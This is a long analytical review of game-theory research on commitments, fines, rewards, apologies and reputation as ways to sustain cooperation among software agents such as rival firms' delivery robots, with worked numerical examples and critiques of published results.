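Joining payments to fakes probably explain the exceptions. At u = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, the payment is 0.27, just above the ε/4 = 0.25 at which fakes start to displace refusers under reward, but under punishment the fine of 0.63 more than cancels it. At γ = 0.6 in the b = 2 game, two fakes earn 0.54 each under reward, slightly more than two refusers, but only 0.18 under punishment. A more accurate conclusion is that rewards are better if most of the budget goes to compliance, and that fines become more useful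 as joining payments grow.

Evidence from people is less favourable to rewards. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which participants could leave the game and the incentives were too small to make cooperation the rational choice. Fines still increased cooperation significantly, while rewards alone increased it only slightly. One explanation it offers is that fines draw attention to misbehaviour. That attention would not affect software that responds only to payoffs, but it might affect agents whose operators read the breach reports.

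### What should count as compliance?

An institution that rewards compliance also has to define what counts as compliance. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let agents leave after committing, which gives both players a fixed payoff σ between 0 and 1. Without incentives, this option made agents more willing to commit, but most then left, and cooperation fell to almost nothing as soon as commitments had a small cost.

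Song and Han compared a strict rule, which rewards only committed agents that cooperate, with a flexible one, which rewards any that don't defect. Under the flexible rule, an agent can commit, then leave and collect the exit payoff σ plus the reward u, whatever its partner does. A cooperator earns more if its partner cooperates, but only u − 1 if its partner defects. As σ rose, agents that committed and left replaced some of the cooperators. Under the strict rule, the same increase mainly reduced the number of agents that committed and then defected, and cooperation remained high. With a low commitment cost and σ = 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to move the population from defection to cooperation.

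The flexible rule produced higher total payoffs when leaving was valuable and the budget was small. For delivery robots, this might happen if a firm that signs up for a crowded street can switch to a nearly empty one. Paying the firm to stick with the crowded street would then be wasteful, but the institution should check that a nearly empty street exists before it pays firms to leave the crowded one.

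### The cost of rewarding everyone

A serious objection to rewards is that they cost more as more agents comply. If all agents comply, the institution pays every one of them in every round, whereas if it fined breaches instead, it would have nobody to fine. Setting the same u for both policies equalises the individual incentives but not the total spending. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues point out in *First carrot, then stick* (2015) that rewarding many cooperators or penalising many defectors is either very expensive or stretches a limited budget too thin.

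*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) compares the cost of rewarding cooperators with the cost of fining defectors. Its model has only cooperators and defectors and no agreements. In the donation game, a cooperator's disadvantage is c + b/(N − 1), or about 1.02 when b = 2, c = 1 and N = 100. Rewards cost less in total than fines if the incentive is smaller than this disadvantage, and more if it is larger. Under weak selection, rewards are therefore cheaper only when the institution wants less than 50% cooperation. Duong and Han conclude that rewards suit populations in which cooperation is rare, and fines suit those in which it needs to be maintained.

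Even this probably understates the cost of rewards. Duong and Han count spending only while cooperators and defectors are both present. This leaves out periods when everyone cooperates, when the institution would reward all N agents and fine none. If those periods are long, they will account for most of the spending.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* recommends hybrid schemes to address the weaknesses of each policy, using rewards to secure participation and fines against persistent cheats. Its own punishment policy is a simple hybrid whenever γ is above 0, because it pays agents to join and fines those that cheat. The payoffs support this combination, since only joining payments reach refusers under punishment, and fines cost nothing while agents comply. The paper also suggests that institutions could adjust the split as agents' behaviour changes, but leaves that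 to future work.

### More cooperation can mean less welfare

An institution can also pay for cooperation that isn't worth its cost. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents gain 2 between them by cooperating, so an agreement is worth making only if ε is below 2. Under punishment without joining payments, agreements stop spreading at exactly that cost. At u = 2, rewards keep agreements spreading up to ε = 6, but those in the additional range from 2 to 6 leave society worse off than mutual defection. At ε = 3, for example, each agent gets 1 from cooperating and spends 1.5 on the arrangement. The subsidy offsets this loss for the agents but not for society as a whole. Song and Han likewise found that high commitment costs eventually caused a net loss even where most agents cooperated.

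Han, Duong and Perc (2024) argue in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* that incentives in general should be judged by welfare, which they define as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. Their model also has no agreement stage, but they note that enforcing commitments has costs that should count. They give each policy an efficiency ratio; at 0.7, the institution spends about 1.43 for every 1 that a cooperator receives.

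At this ratio, welfare was highest when each cooperator received about 1.2, although only about half the population cooperated. The institution spends 1.71 to deliver 1.2, so 0.51 is lost per cooperator, out of the 1 that mutual cooperation yields. A larger reward would bring in more cooperators but also increase the loss on each existing one. For fines with an efficiency ratio of 3, the best impact was about 1.6, with about 80% cooperation.

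Han and colleagues found that reward produced positive welfare over a much wider range than punishment did. A reward moves money from the institution to an agent, whereas a fine in their model uses up both the institution's money and the defector's. They report that fines produced positive welfare only at efficiency ratios above 2, which seems too strict. Cooperation depends on the size of the fine, not on what it costs to impose, so a fine of 1.6 should give about 80% cooperation at any ratio. At a ratio of 1, each defector would account for a loss of 3.2, and average welfare would be about 0.8 − 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.16, which is small but positive.

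Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, prove a sharper result. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, rewards with the same effect on the recipient give at least as much welfare whenever the efficiency is at least:

(N − 2)/[N + 2(N − 1)H], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)

For 100 agents, this is about 0.09, so rewards are better unless more than nine-tenths of the money is lost in delivery. The best fine was often zero, and they found an exception only by setting the benefit of cooperating at 25 times its cost. But like Duong and Han, they count only the periods in which both types are present. This biases the comparison against fines, because it leaves out periods of full cooperation, when a credible threat produces welfare without any spending. The theorem therefore applies well to a population in transition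 but poorly to one that has settled into compliance.

The answer also depends on whether the institution's spending counts as a loss. Song and Han treat a reward as a transfer, worth as much to the agent as it costs the institution, so it cancels out of their welfare total. This is reasonable if the money comes from the same firms that receive it and collecting it costs nothing. Otherwise the institution should count the cost of raising and distributing the money, which grows with the number of agents it pays.

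It also matters whom an institution rewards. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models populations in which some cooperators also reward or punish their peers, giving up some of their own payoff to do so. Cooperation and welfare both improved substantially when an institution rewarded these agents, but subsidizing cooperators that neither rewarded nor punished anyone had little effect. Among punishments, only fining defectors directly was consistently effective. The model doesn't include commitments either, but it supports spending money on agents that make defection unprofitable for others, as committed cooperators do by withholding cooperation from refusers.

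### A worked allocation

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma above describes the firms' situation, an agreement costs ε = 1 to arrange, and the institution has u = 2 to spend per agent at each meeting. The agreement is worth making, since each agent gains 1 from cooperating and spends 0.5 on the arrangement. All four allocations below leave more than 1 for compliance, so committed cooperators beat fakes under each. The third column gives the chance that one committed cooperator takes over a population of 100 refusers at β = 0.1. A neutral mutant's chance would be 1%.

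| Policy | Joining payment | Chance of taking over | Spending per agent once all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 2 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Compliance reward of 2 | 0 | 3.9% | 2 |
| Fine of 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 0.5 |
| Compliance reward of 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 2 |

The third policy (γ = 0.25) looks best. It triples the chance of getting started compared with fines alone, and comes close to the best reward policy at a quarter of the running cost. Even if every agent cheated, the joining payments and fines together would cost no more than the budget of 2. But refusers can still exploit unconditional cooperators, so the institution should keep testing occasionally what agents do without an agreement. Once nearly everyone has joined, the institution could phase out the joining payment, because at ε = 1 the agreement is attractive without it.

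The saving matters most when payments are inefficient. If administration uses up a fifth of the money, delivering 2 to an agent costs 2.5, and the 0.5 lost equals the agent's entire gain from the agreement. Delivering 0.5 instead loses only 0.125.

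## What happens when agreements fail by mistake or nobody can enforce them?

Fines and compliance rewards treat every broken agreement as deliberate, and they rely on somebody to collect or pay the money. But robots also break agreements because a sensor fails or a message arrives late, and two firms that rarely meet may have no court or marketplace in common. Han found that mistakes in deciding whether to join an agreement can help cooperation. However, when an agent that has already joined makes a mistake, its partner loses the benefit it expected.

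### Leaving, retaliating or apologising

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studied mistakes in agreements that cover many rounds. Two agents can agree to cooperate in every round of a donation game with benefit b = 2 and cost c = 1. The proposer pays ε = 0.25 once, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so a pair plays ten rounds on average. In each round, an agent may do the opposite of what it intended. The first defection, deliberate or not, ends the agreement and costs the defector δ = 4.

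If each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, an agreement between two honest agents covers about 8.5 of their ten rounds on average, compared with only 3.7 if the rate is 10%. After a breach, agents in the model can stop playing or continue without an agreement. The most successful strategies usually kept playing and defected in every remaining round, which Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call revenge. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, did less well, although it led in the same game when agreements were unavailable and mistakes were rare.

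"Revenge" may be too strong a word. Retaliating and leaving both earn 0 against a partner that also defects, except in occasional rounds of accidental cooperation. Any further advantage of retaliating must come from partners that keep cooperating after the breach, so retaliation is partly exploitation.

An apology is a third option. The agent that made the mistake pays its partner an amount φ, the partner forgives it, and the agreement continues. With a 10% mistake rate, two honest agents that apologise earn 9 each over ten rounds before subtracting the arrangement cost, compared with about 4 each if they retaliate. The apology payments cancel out on average because both agents make mistakes equally often. With a 1% mistake rate, the gap narrows to 9.9 against 8.4.

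### How much should an apology cost?

A partner in this model can't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection, so an agent that cheats can apologise too. The table shows what happens in each round if one agent always defects and apologises while the other cooperates. Two honest agents would earn 1 each.

| Apology payment φ | Cheat earns (b − φ) | Honest partner earns (φ − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
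| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

When the apology payment φ is 0.5, the cheat gains 15 over ten rounds and its partner loses 5. The agreement never ends, because the partner forgives every defection. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that such cheats took over when φ was less than c, the cost of cooperating, and that there was then less cooperation than with retaliation alone. An apology therefore has to cost the defector more than cooperating would have.

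The condition is φ > c against cheats that propose agreements themselves, and the published condition against cheats that only accept them is φ > c + 3ε/4, or 1.19 in this example. The second formula counts the whole arrangement cost, ε, against a single round. If ε is spread over ten rounds, the threshold is only about 1.02.

The paper gives the full range as c < φ < δ. Apologising agents did best within it, but when mistakes were frequent they stayed ahead only until φ reached about 7. Above that level, honest agents that never apologise did better, probably because such an agent loses 4 for its own mistake but receives φ for its partner's. When agents could set their own terms, those that demanded a larger apology than they offered always did badly.

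Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues like apologies partly because they need no outside institution. The payoffs support this when the relationship is long. With 10% mistakes, each further round is worth 0.9 under the agreement and 0.1 without it. An agent that expects nine more rounds would lose 7.2 if the agreement ended, so it should pay an apology of 2 even if nobody could collect δ. Two more rounds are enough to justify an apology just above 1. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet its partner again has no such reason to pay.

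The payment also matters less if agents can't fake an apology. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which models guilt and apology, lists both costly apologies and unfakeable ones as ways to end cycles of retaliation. For a robot, the equivalent of an unfakeable apology might be a tamper-proof log showing that its sensor failed.

### Reputation instead of a breach payment

Strangers can still hold each other to an agreement if other agents are watching. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han replace the breach payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma with reputation. Two agents meet at random, and each decides whether it is willing to commit. If both are willing, they announce a joint commitment and each pays ε. All the other agents then see whether the two cooperate.

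Agents using the model's main strategy, which can be called the careful upholder, commit only with partners they consider good and cooperate only under an agreement. Their rivals include naive upholders, which commit with anyone and keep their agreements, and several kinds of defectors and fake committers.

Agents form a good opinion of those who cooperate under an agreement and a bad opinion of those who defect under one. When there is no agreement, they judge neither party.

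This last part solves an old problem in research on indirect reciprocity, where agents cooperate with those that have treated others well. An honest agent must be able to refuse a partner it distrusts without damaging its own reputation. Under the rule called image scoring, any defection looks bad, even against a distrusted partner. Second-order rules also consider the partner's reputation, so an agent that defects against a partner in bad standing keeps its good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls this justified punishment. However, observers may disagree about the partner's standing.

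| Judging rule | Opinion of an honest agent that defects against a partner it distrusts |
|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad |
| Staying (a second-order rule) | Bad if the observer considers the partner good, otherwise unchanged |
| Joint commitment | Unchanged, because the two made no agreement |

An agent can choose whether to enter an agreement, even though it can't control what observers think of its partner. Observers therefore need to know whether an agreement existed and whether each party kept it, but they don't need to agree about anyone's character.

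Krellner and Han also limit judgement to agreements that both sides accepted. If agents were accountable for one-sided offers, a partner could escape judgement by never making one, and the other would then have no reason to make one either. If refusing an offer counted against an agent, a suspected cheat could pressure it by making offers.

### How well does reputation work?

Krellner and Han started their simulations with 100 defectors. When observers misread 1% of actions, agents came to cooperate more than 70% of the time in almost all settings where the gain from mutual cooperation, b − c, exceeded ε. Without misreadings, they cooperated close to 90% of the time.

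Reputation can strongly deter cheating. An agent that cheats saves c = 1 but loses later agreements worth b − c − ε each. With b = 5.5 and ε = 1, each agreement is worth 3.5, so losing one outweighs the gain from cheating. With b = 2 and ε = 0.05, each is worth 0.95, so the agent must lose two before the loss exceeds the gain.

Honest populations still give way to dishonest ones, much as they do in the models with breach payments. Misreadings lead a careful upholder to distrust 1% of its honest partners and miss out on agreements with them, so naive upholders earn slightly more. At b = 5.5 and ε = 1, one naive upholder has a 3.5% chance of taking over a careful population, while one careful upholder has a 0.1% chance of taking over a naive one. A fake committer that commits with anyone then has a 65% chance of taking over the naive population. Cooperation also falls somewhat when b is very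 high, because agents lose more from each missed agreement.

For the same values, the fixation formula gives a single careful upholder about a 13% chance of taking over a population of defectors, not the 97% that Krellner and Han report. A lone upholder finds no willing partner and earns 0, just like the defectors, so it is as likely to disappear at the first change as to gain a follower, and its chance of taking over can't be above 50%. The 13% is still thirteen times the neutral chance. The cooperation rates above come from separate simulations.

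Krellner and Han make the demanding assumptions that every agent sees every interaction and that nobody is ever wrong about whether an agreement existed. They did not test what happens when these assumptions fail. Robots could meet the second with a public register of signed agreements, but reliable reports of who kept the agreements would be harder to obtain.

The model also treats observers' errors as independent, so an honest agent with 50 observers practically never loses everyone's trust at once. If all the observers relied on one data feed that was wrong 5% of the time, the agent would lose everyone's trust after one agreement in twenty. It then couldn't enter another agreement to regain trust unless a naive agent accepted it. Krellner and Han suggest letting agents also earn trust by cooperating outside agreements, but they have not tested this rule.

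Two further weaknesses matter for software. All agents start with a good reputation, so a firm could cheat and then register the same robot under a new name. An observer's opinion also depends on the last agreement it saw, regardless of how much that agreement was worth. A robot could honour many small agreements, break a large one, and then restore its reputation by honouring another small one, if anyone would still deal with it. A designer could make new identities harder to obtain and give larger agreements more weight.

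### Conditional and unconditional commitment

An agent may also leave a joint job because something better comes up. Suppose lifting a crate takes two robots from different firms, and each could do another job instead. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, analyses a game of this kind. An agent that leaves gets w for certain. An agent that stays gets S if its partner also stays and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent has its own S, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and doesn't know its partner's.

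Agents that doubt each other can abandon the joint job even when both would gain from it. At w = 0.3, an agent that was sure of its partner would stay whenever its S was above 0.3. But a partner that follows this rule stays only 70% of the time, so staying is worthwhile only above 0.43. As the agents keep adjusting to each other, the threshold rises to 0.53, 0.63 and 0.81, then exceeds 1, so nobody stays. Some cooperation can survive only if w is below 1/4.

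Quillien then lets each agent send a gift at a cost of g before choosing. An agent that intends to leave has no reason to send one, because its payoff doesn't depend on what its partner does. The gift is therefore a credible signal, and it can have either of two stable meanings:

- **Conditional commitment:** "I will stay if you also send a gift." This is stable if w < 1 − 2√g.
- **Unconditional commitment:** "I will stay whatever you send." This is stable if w < (1 − g)/2.

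At g = 0.05, the limit on w is 0.55 for conditional commitment and 0.475 for unconditional commitment. Conditional commitment withstands better outside offers than unconditional commitment does when the gift cost g is below about 0.07, and the reverse is true above that. The simulations also tended to produce conditional commitment when g was low and unconditional commitment when it was high. At w = 0.3 and g = 0.05, the formulas imply that pairs complete the job 38% of the time with conditional commitment, 35% with unconditional commitment, and never without gifts.

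Conditional commitment is harder to start than unconditional commitment. If only one agent uses it and the others always leave, that agent loses out by giving gifts and never receives one, so it leaves too. An agent that commits unconditionally can succeed if the others happen to respond to gifts.

Free messages helped populations escape from a state in which everyone left, but mostly when w was below 1/4. Above that, the messages gradually lost their meaning because agents that intended to leave could send them too. Cheap talk can therefore help agents reach a good outcome that is already stable, but it can't make an unstable one last.

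The gift doesn't have to benefit the partner, since the conditions depend only on what the giver gives up. A robot could signal commitment by using up battery power to reach the crate early. But if a trusted party can hold money, a refundable deposit is usually better, because agents that keep their word recover a deposit but not a gift.

### Commitment as a disposition

An agent's character can sometimes commit it to a course of action without any agreement. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) develops the economist Robert Frank's idea that moral feelings evolved because they commit people to behaviour that will not be in their interest when the time comes. Acting honestly may put a person at a disadvantage, but a reputation for honesty makes others willing to deal with them. This mechanism works without repeated meetings or a network of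 neighbours, but it requires others to know who is committed.

Such commitments don't always serve the common good. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player known to reject low offers will receive better ones, but this only changes how the two divide the money. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that even commitments that harm the common good can evolve.

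The technology game shows how this could happen with robots. In the version with b = 2 and α = 0.5, a robot gets the pavement without paying compensation if others can see that it never gives way. Other firms then have a reason to build robots that never give way either, and when two of these meet, each earns only 0.5. If programs can prove to one another how they will behave, a shared system may need to restrict what they can commit to.

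### Experiments with people

Researchers who model commitments often cite public goods experiments, in which participants divide money between a private account and a group account. In *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, Chen and Komorita (1994) compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge in two experiments. Pledges increased cooperation, but the size of the increase depended on how binding the pledge was.

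*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) reports figures for two of these conditions. Contributions reached up to 73% of participants' money when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, and were 36% when it bound only the person making it. Nobody could refuse or fake a commitment in the first condition, so it is closer to a tax that any member can propose than to a voluntary agreement.

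Commitments that bound only the person making them also had little effect in *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments* (2006). Members of four-person groups could commit to a minimum contribution for the next five rounds, but average contributions were no higher than in groups without this option. Both results fit the models' assumption that proposers need some protection against partners that don't reciprocate.

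Kurzban and colleagues tested whether small steps could provide that protection. They divided 50 students into ten groups of five, and each group played ten rounds of 90 seconds. Each student had 50 tokens per round, and every token put into the group account paid a third of its value to each member. All members could watch the contributions change. In half the groups, students could only increase their contributions during a round, so each increase was a small commitment. In the other half, they could also take tokens back.

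The average difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). However, contributions fell from round to round when students could take tokens back and stayed fairly stable when they couldn't, and this difference in trend was significant. A second experiment, with 100 students, varied whether participants saw the lowest or highest contribution in their group. Most were willing to give about as much as the lowest contributor or slightly more. This looks like conditional commitment, but the effect of one-way contributions is uncertain, since a 2025 discussion paper is titled *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*.

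Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, members who kept the agreement got their deposits back. If too few joined, all members got their deposits back and the group played without an agreement. The scheme achieved almost the full possible benefit when everyone had to join, but was far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when only some had to.

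This supports the prediction that an agreement arranged by a third party needs a high participation threshold F. It has less bearing on the intermediate thresholds that often worked best when members arranged agreements themselves. According to Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, participants in the deposit experiment also cooperated less after an agreement failed to form than when they had no chance to join one. This behavior resembles the strategies in their model that defect whenever there is no agreement.

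In a later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits helped even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable. This is harder to reconcile with the models, in which fake committers take over when the breach payment is too small. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that a deposit also helps people coordinate.

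### Why the results may not carry over to machines

The small deposits show most clearly why these experiments are weak evidence about software. In the mapping example, a firm that skips its survey gains 0.4. A person who has put down a deposit of 0.2 may do the survey anyway, out of guilt or because the others are doing it. A program that only compares payoffs would skip it and come out 0.2 ahead. Kurzban and colleagues attribute their results to people's dislike of unequal contributions, which a delivery robot won't have unless someone programs it in.

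The experiments also do not test the models' central claim about which strategies will spread through a population. They show how people respond to a set of rules over a few rounds. With only five groups per condition, Kurzban and colleagues could have missed even a fairly large average effect.

Designers would learn more by testing the deposit scheme with the programs that will use it, and by varying the deposit around the point where cheating stops being profitable. Programs that ignore small deposits would need the full breach payment. These tests should include agents built on language models, which can also break agreements and may respond to incentives differently from both people and simple payoff-maximisers.

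## Do the results hold on networks and for agents that learn?

Most of the models so far assume that agents meet at random and copy those who earn more, which doesn't fit delivery robots well. Studies on networks relax the assumption of random meetings, and other experiments use agents that learn from their own results instead of copying higher earners.

### Public goods on a grid

Flores and Han dropped the first assumption by placing 10,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid. Each agent plays the public goods game in five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. An agreement takes effect in a group if at least F members commit. Agents sum their payoffs from all five groups and copy random neighbours by the Fermi rule, with a high imitation strength of β = 10.

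On the grid, blocking an agreement leaves a player worse off than its neighbours. Suppose that r = 3 and c = 1, and that one refuser appears among committed cooperators, which contribute only under an agreement. If F = 5, the refuser blocks the agreement in all five of its groups and earns 0. Each neighbour shares only two of those groups and earns 2 in each of its other three, for a total of 6, so the refuser copies a neighbour. In an isolated group, everyone would have earned 0 and the refuser would have had no higher earner to copy.

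If F = 4, the lone refuser earns 12 and its neighbours earn 8.8, so refusing spreads at first. But two adjacent refusers block both of the groups they share, so each earns 7.2, about the same as the agents around them.

However, agreements alone did little to increase cooperation. When F was 1 or 2, only agents that refuse to commit survived. The most successful of these were opportunists, which defect when an agreement forms and cooperate when none does. When F was 4 or 5, only agents that commit survived, but many of them were fake committers. In both cases, the population cooperated about as much as it would have without agreements. Agreements helped without incentives only at F = 3, where committed cooperators and opportunists could invade each other.

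Fines changed the results as follows:

| Threshold F | Survivors without incentives | Effect of fining cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusers | None, because no agreements form |
| 2 | Refusers | Small improvement |
| 3 | Both | Weak fines keep cooperation alive, but it never takes over |
| 4 | Committers | Weak fines keep cooperation alive, and strong ones let it take over |
| 5 | Committers | Strong fines let cooperation take over |

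The difference between F = 3 and F = 5 probably depends on which kind of defector an honest agent faces. At F = 5, its main rivals are fake committers. They count towards the threshold, so the agreement forms and the honest agent contributes. Only the fine then protects the honest agent. At F = 3, many of the defectors are refusers. An honest agent can protect itself against them by defecting wherever too few agents commit, so a weaker fine is enough. Strong fines work best at high thresholds because nearly every defector there has signed an agreement and can be fined.

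Flores and Han divide a fixed total fine among the cheats in each group, so the fine deters less when cheating is common. In one of their examples, r is 3.6, the fines in a group total 0.95, and an agent saves 0.28 by cheating. A lone cheat pays the full 0.95 and loses heavily, but five cheats pay only 0.19 each, and none of them would gain by starting to comply. Fining each breach more than 0.28 would avoid this problem.

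Rewards for compliance worked about equally well at every threshold because, as in Han's model of institutional incentives, refusing to commit avoids fines but forfeits rewards. But at F = 4, fines gave cooperation a larger advantage than rewards did. At F = 2, a small reward kept committed cooperators ahead only while r was below about 4. Above that, opportunists took over, and cooperation dropped for a while because nobody still qualified for the reward.

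Committed cooperators, fakes and refusers also cycled on the grid, as they did in well-mixed populations, and committed cooperators returned by forming clusters. The cycle sustained some cooperation at F = 5 even at r = 1.1, where contributing produces hardly anything, but defection dominated if the fine was too small.

These results support the predictions that penalties must be large enough and that enough members must participate. They can't show whether the cost of arranging agreements must also be low, because agents here arrange them at no cost.

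### Networks with highly connected agents

The thesis *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* does include the arrangement cost. It compares the technology game on square grids and on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. As in the well-mixed model, commitments improved coordination and welfare on both, especially when crowding was severe and the arrangement cost was low relative to the benefit of coordinating.

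Without commitments, agents on scale-free networks coordinated slightly better than agents on grids. With commitments, welfare was similar on both when crowding was severe, and slightly lower on scale-free networks when crowding was mild.

In *Emergence of Cooperation using Commitments and Complex Network Dynamics*, Hasan and Raja (2013) let agents choose whom to approach. Their 5,000 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on scale-free networks, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each agent finds its wealthiest neighbour and offers a commitment if that neighbour earns more than the agent does. The two form a coalition, whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. The proposer loses ε = 0.005, and a member that leaves for another coalition loses 10 as a penalty.

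The penalty must exceed T to make the offer attractive, but here it also has an upper limit. Agents often start in a poor coalition and need to be able to leave it. Under Hasan and Raja's rule, they can do so only if half their payoff exceeds the penalty. An agent with d neighbours, half of them in its coalition, earns d(R + P)/2. For a penalty of 10, this leads to the requirement:

d ≥ 4 × 10/(R + P) = 10

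In the one-shot models, raising δ far above its threshold brought little benefit but did no harm. A penalty for leaving, however, can trap agents in an agreement that no longer suits them.

When agents copied their best-earning neighbour without making commitments, an average of 2,825 cooperated if each agent had at least two neighbours, 401 if each had at least three, and none if each had at least five. With commitments and at least ten neighbours each, agents ended up in an average of 1.44 coalitions, or in one when they had more equal numbers of neighbours. Two to four coalitions usually remained when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another.

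These averages show that the condition on d does not guarantee a single coalition, although Hasan and Raja present it as a guarantee. Much of the cooperation is also built into their rules. A wealthy neighbour cannot refuse an offer, and members can leave a coalition but can't stay in it and cheat. The simulations therefore show how high an exit penalty can be, but not whether agreements survive fake committers or refusers. They use a single value of ε, so they provide little evidence about arrangement costs.

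### Copying others or learning from experience

An agent that learns by reinforcement tries different actions and gradually favours those that have worked well for it. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation requires agents to reveal their strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. A reinforcement learner needs only its own results, so it can improve even if rival firms keep theirs secret.

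A common method, Q-learning, keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After the agent earns a payoff π and reaches a new situation s′, it updates the score:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[π + λ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate η determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and λ determines how much future payoffs count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score but occasionally tries one at random.

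Simpler forms of learning are closely related to imitation. If x is the share of agents using strategy A, the takeover formulas given earlier imply that the number of A-users changes at each imitation step by an average of:

T⁺ − T⁻ = x(1 − x) tanh[β(f_A − f_B)/2]

For small payoff differences, this is approximately x(1 − x)β(f_A − f_B)/2. Now let x be the probability that a single learner plays A. Suppose that after earning a payoff u between 0 and 1, it moves the probability of the action it just took a fraction ηu of the way towards 1. The average change in x is:

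x × ηu_A(1 − x) − (1 − x) × ηu_B x = ηx(1 − x)(u_A − u_B)

Both expressions have the form of the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. A slow learner's habits therefore change, on average, much as strategies do in a large, well-mixed population. The match is only approximate for Q-learning, which also accounts for future payoffs and different situations.

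On a network, imitation and learning can lead to different results. Suppose one fake committer appears among committed cooperators on the grid, with r = 3, and pays a fine of 0.5 in each group. It earns 9.5 in total, while its neighbours earn only 8.8 because it has cheated them in two of their groups, so they copy it. A learner in the fake's position would compare 9.5 with the 10 it could earn by complying, and would stop cheating. Preventing this first step of imitation takes a fine above 0.64 per group, whereas a fine above 0.4 is enough to deter a learner.

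Learning can also make an agreement unnecessary. In the technology game with b = 2 and α = 0.5, suppose H-players and L-players alternate like the squares of a chessboard. An L-player earns 4 from its four neighbours and sees each of them earning 8. An imitator would therefore switch to H and earn only 2, while a learner that had tried both would keep playing L. But with b = 5, the same L-player could raise its payoff from 4 to 8 by switching, so learners would still need an agreement.

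Reinforcement learners can also cooperate without an agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zheng and colleagues review simulations in which two Q-learners cooperated often if they learned slowly and gave future payoffs enough weight, but otherwise rarely or never. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that cooperation on a grid emerged more readily with Q-learning than with the Fermi rule when agents could consider their surroundings. The 2026 review reports that letting agents opt out helped further. Experiments on commitment among learners therefore need to include learners without contracts for comparison.

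### Contracts that learning agents can sign

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) made this comparison in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, and any other agent can veto it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors get −2 each and two cooperators get −1 each. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

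Christoffersen and colleagues trained two, four or eight agents in five games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Two of the games involve unequal roles like those of the delivery robots. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. A contract can transfer reward to the cleaners for each piece of waste they remove. In Emergency Merge, each moment of delay reduces an ambulance's reward by 100 and that of each car ahead of it by only 1, and the ambulance can transfer reward to the cars for letting it through. This resembles a robot with an urgent delivery buying use of the pavement from one with time to spare.

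In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint outcome at all three group sizes. Agents that trained separately did much worse, as did agents that could give each other reward without a contract. In Emergency Merge, agents with contracts did clearly better than separately trained agents and about as well as a central program that chose every agent's action.

The public goods game tests more directly whether agents can find a sufficient penalty. It uses r = 1.2, so in a group of eight an agent gains 0.85 by withholding a contribution of 1. This is also the fine the third-party model requires, (N − r)c/N. Contracts could set the payment anywhere between 0 and 1.2, and agents trained with the standard method learned to make effective contracts.

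In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training worked less well. Agents had to judge a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained them first to play under random contracts, and then to propose and accept contracts. With this method, contracts at least matched central control in every complex game except a two-agent game in which the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way.

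To help agents explore, the program in the second training stage consulted only two of the agents that had not made the proposal, which made participation easier than a full veto would. If each agent independently accepts with 80% probability, two will both accept 64% of the time, but all seven others in a group of eight will accept only 21% of the time.

Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that, if contracts can be detailed enough and one agent makes all the proposals, self-interested agents will always reach the best joint outcome in equilibrium. The proof uses a penalty as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game, and it lets the proposer keep the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the proposer could charge its partner 1 for signing. The proposer would then end with 0 and the partner with −2, which is what the partner would have had without a contract. The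 experiments mostly avoided this by allowing only simple contracts. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose, as is normal for rival firms.

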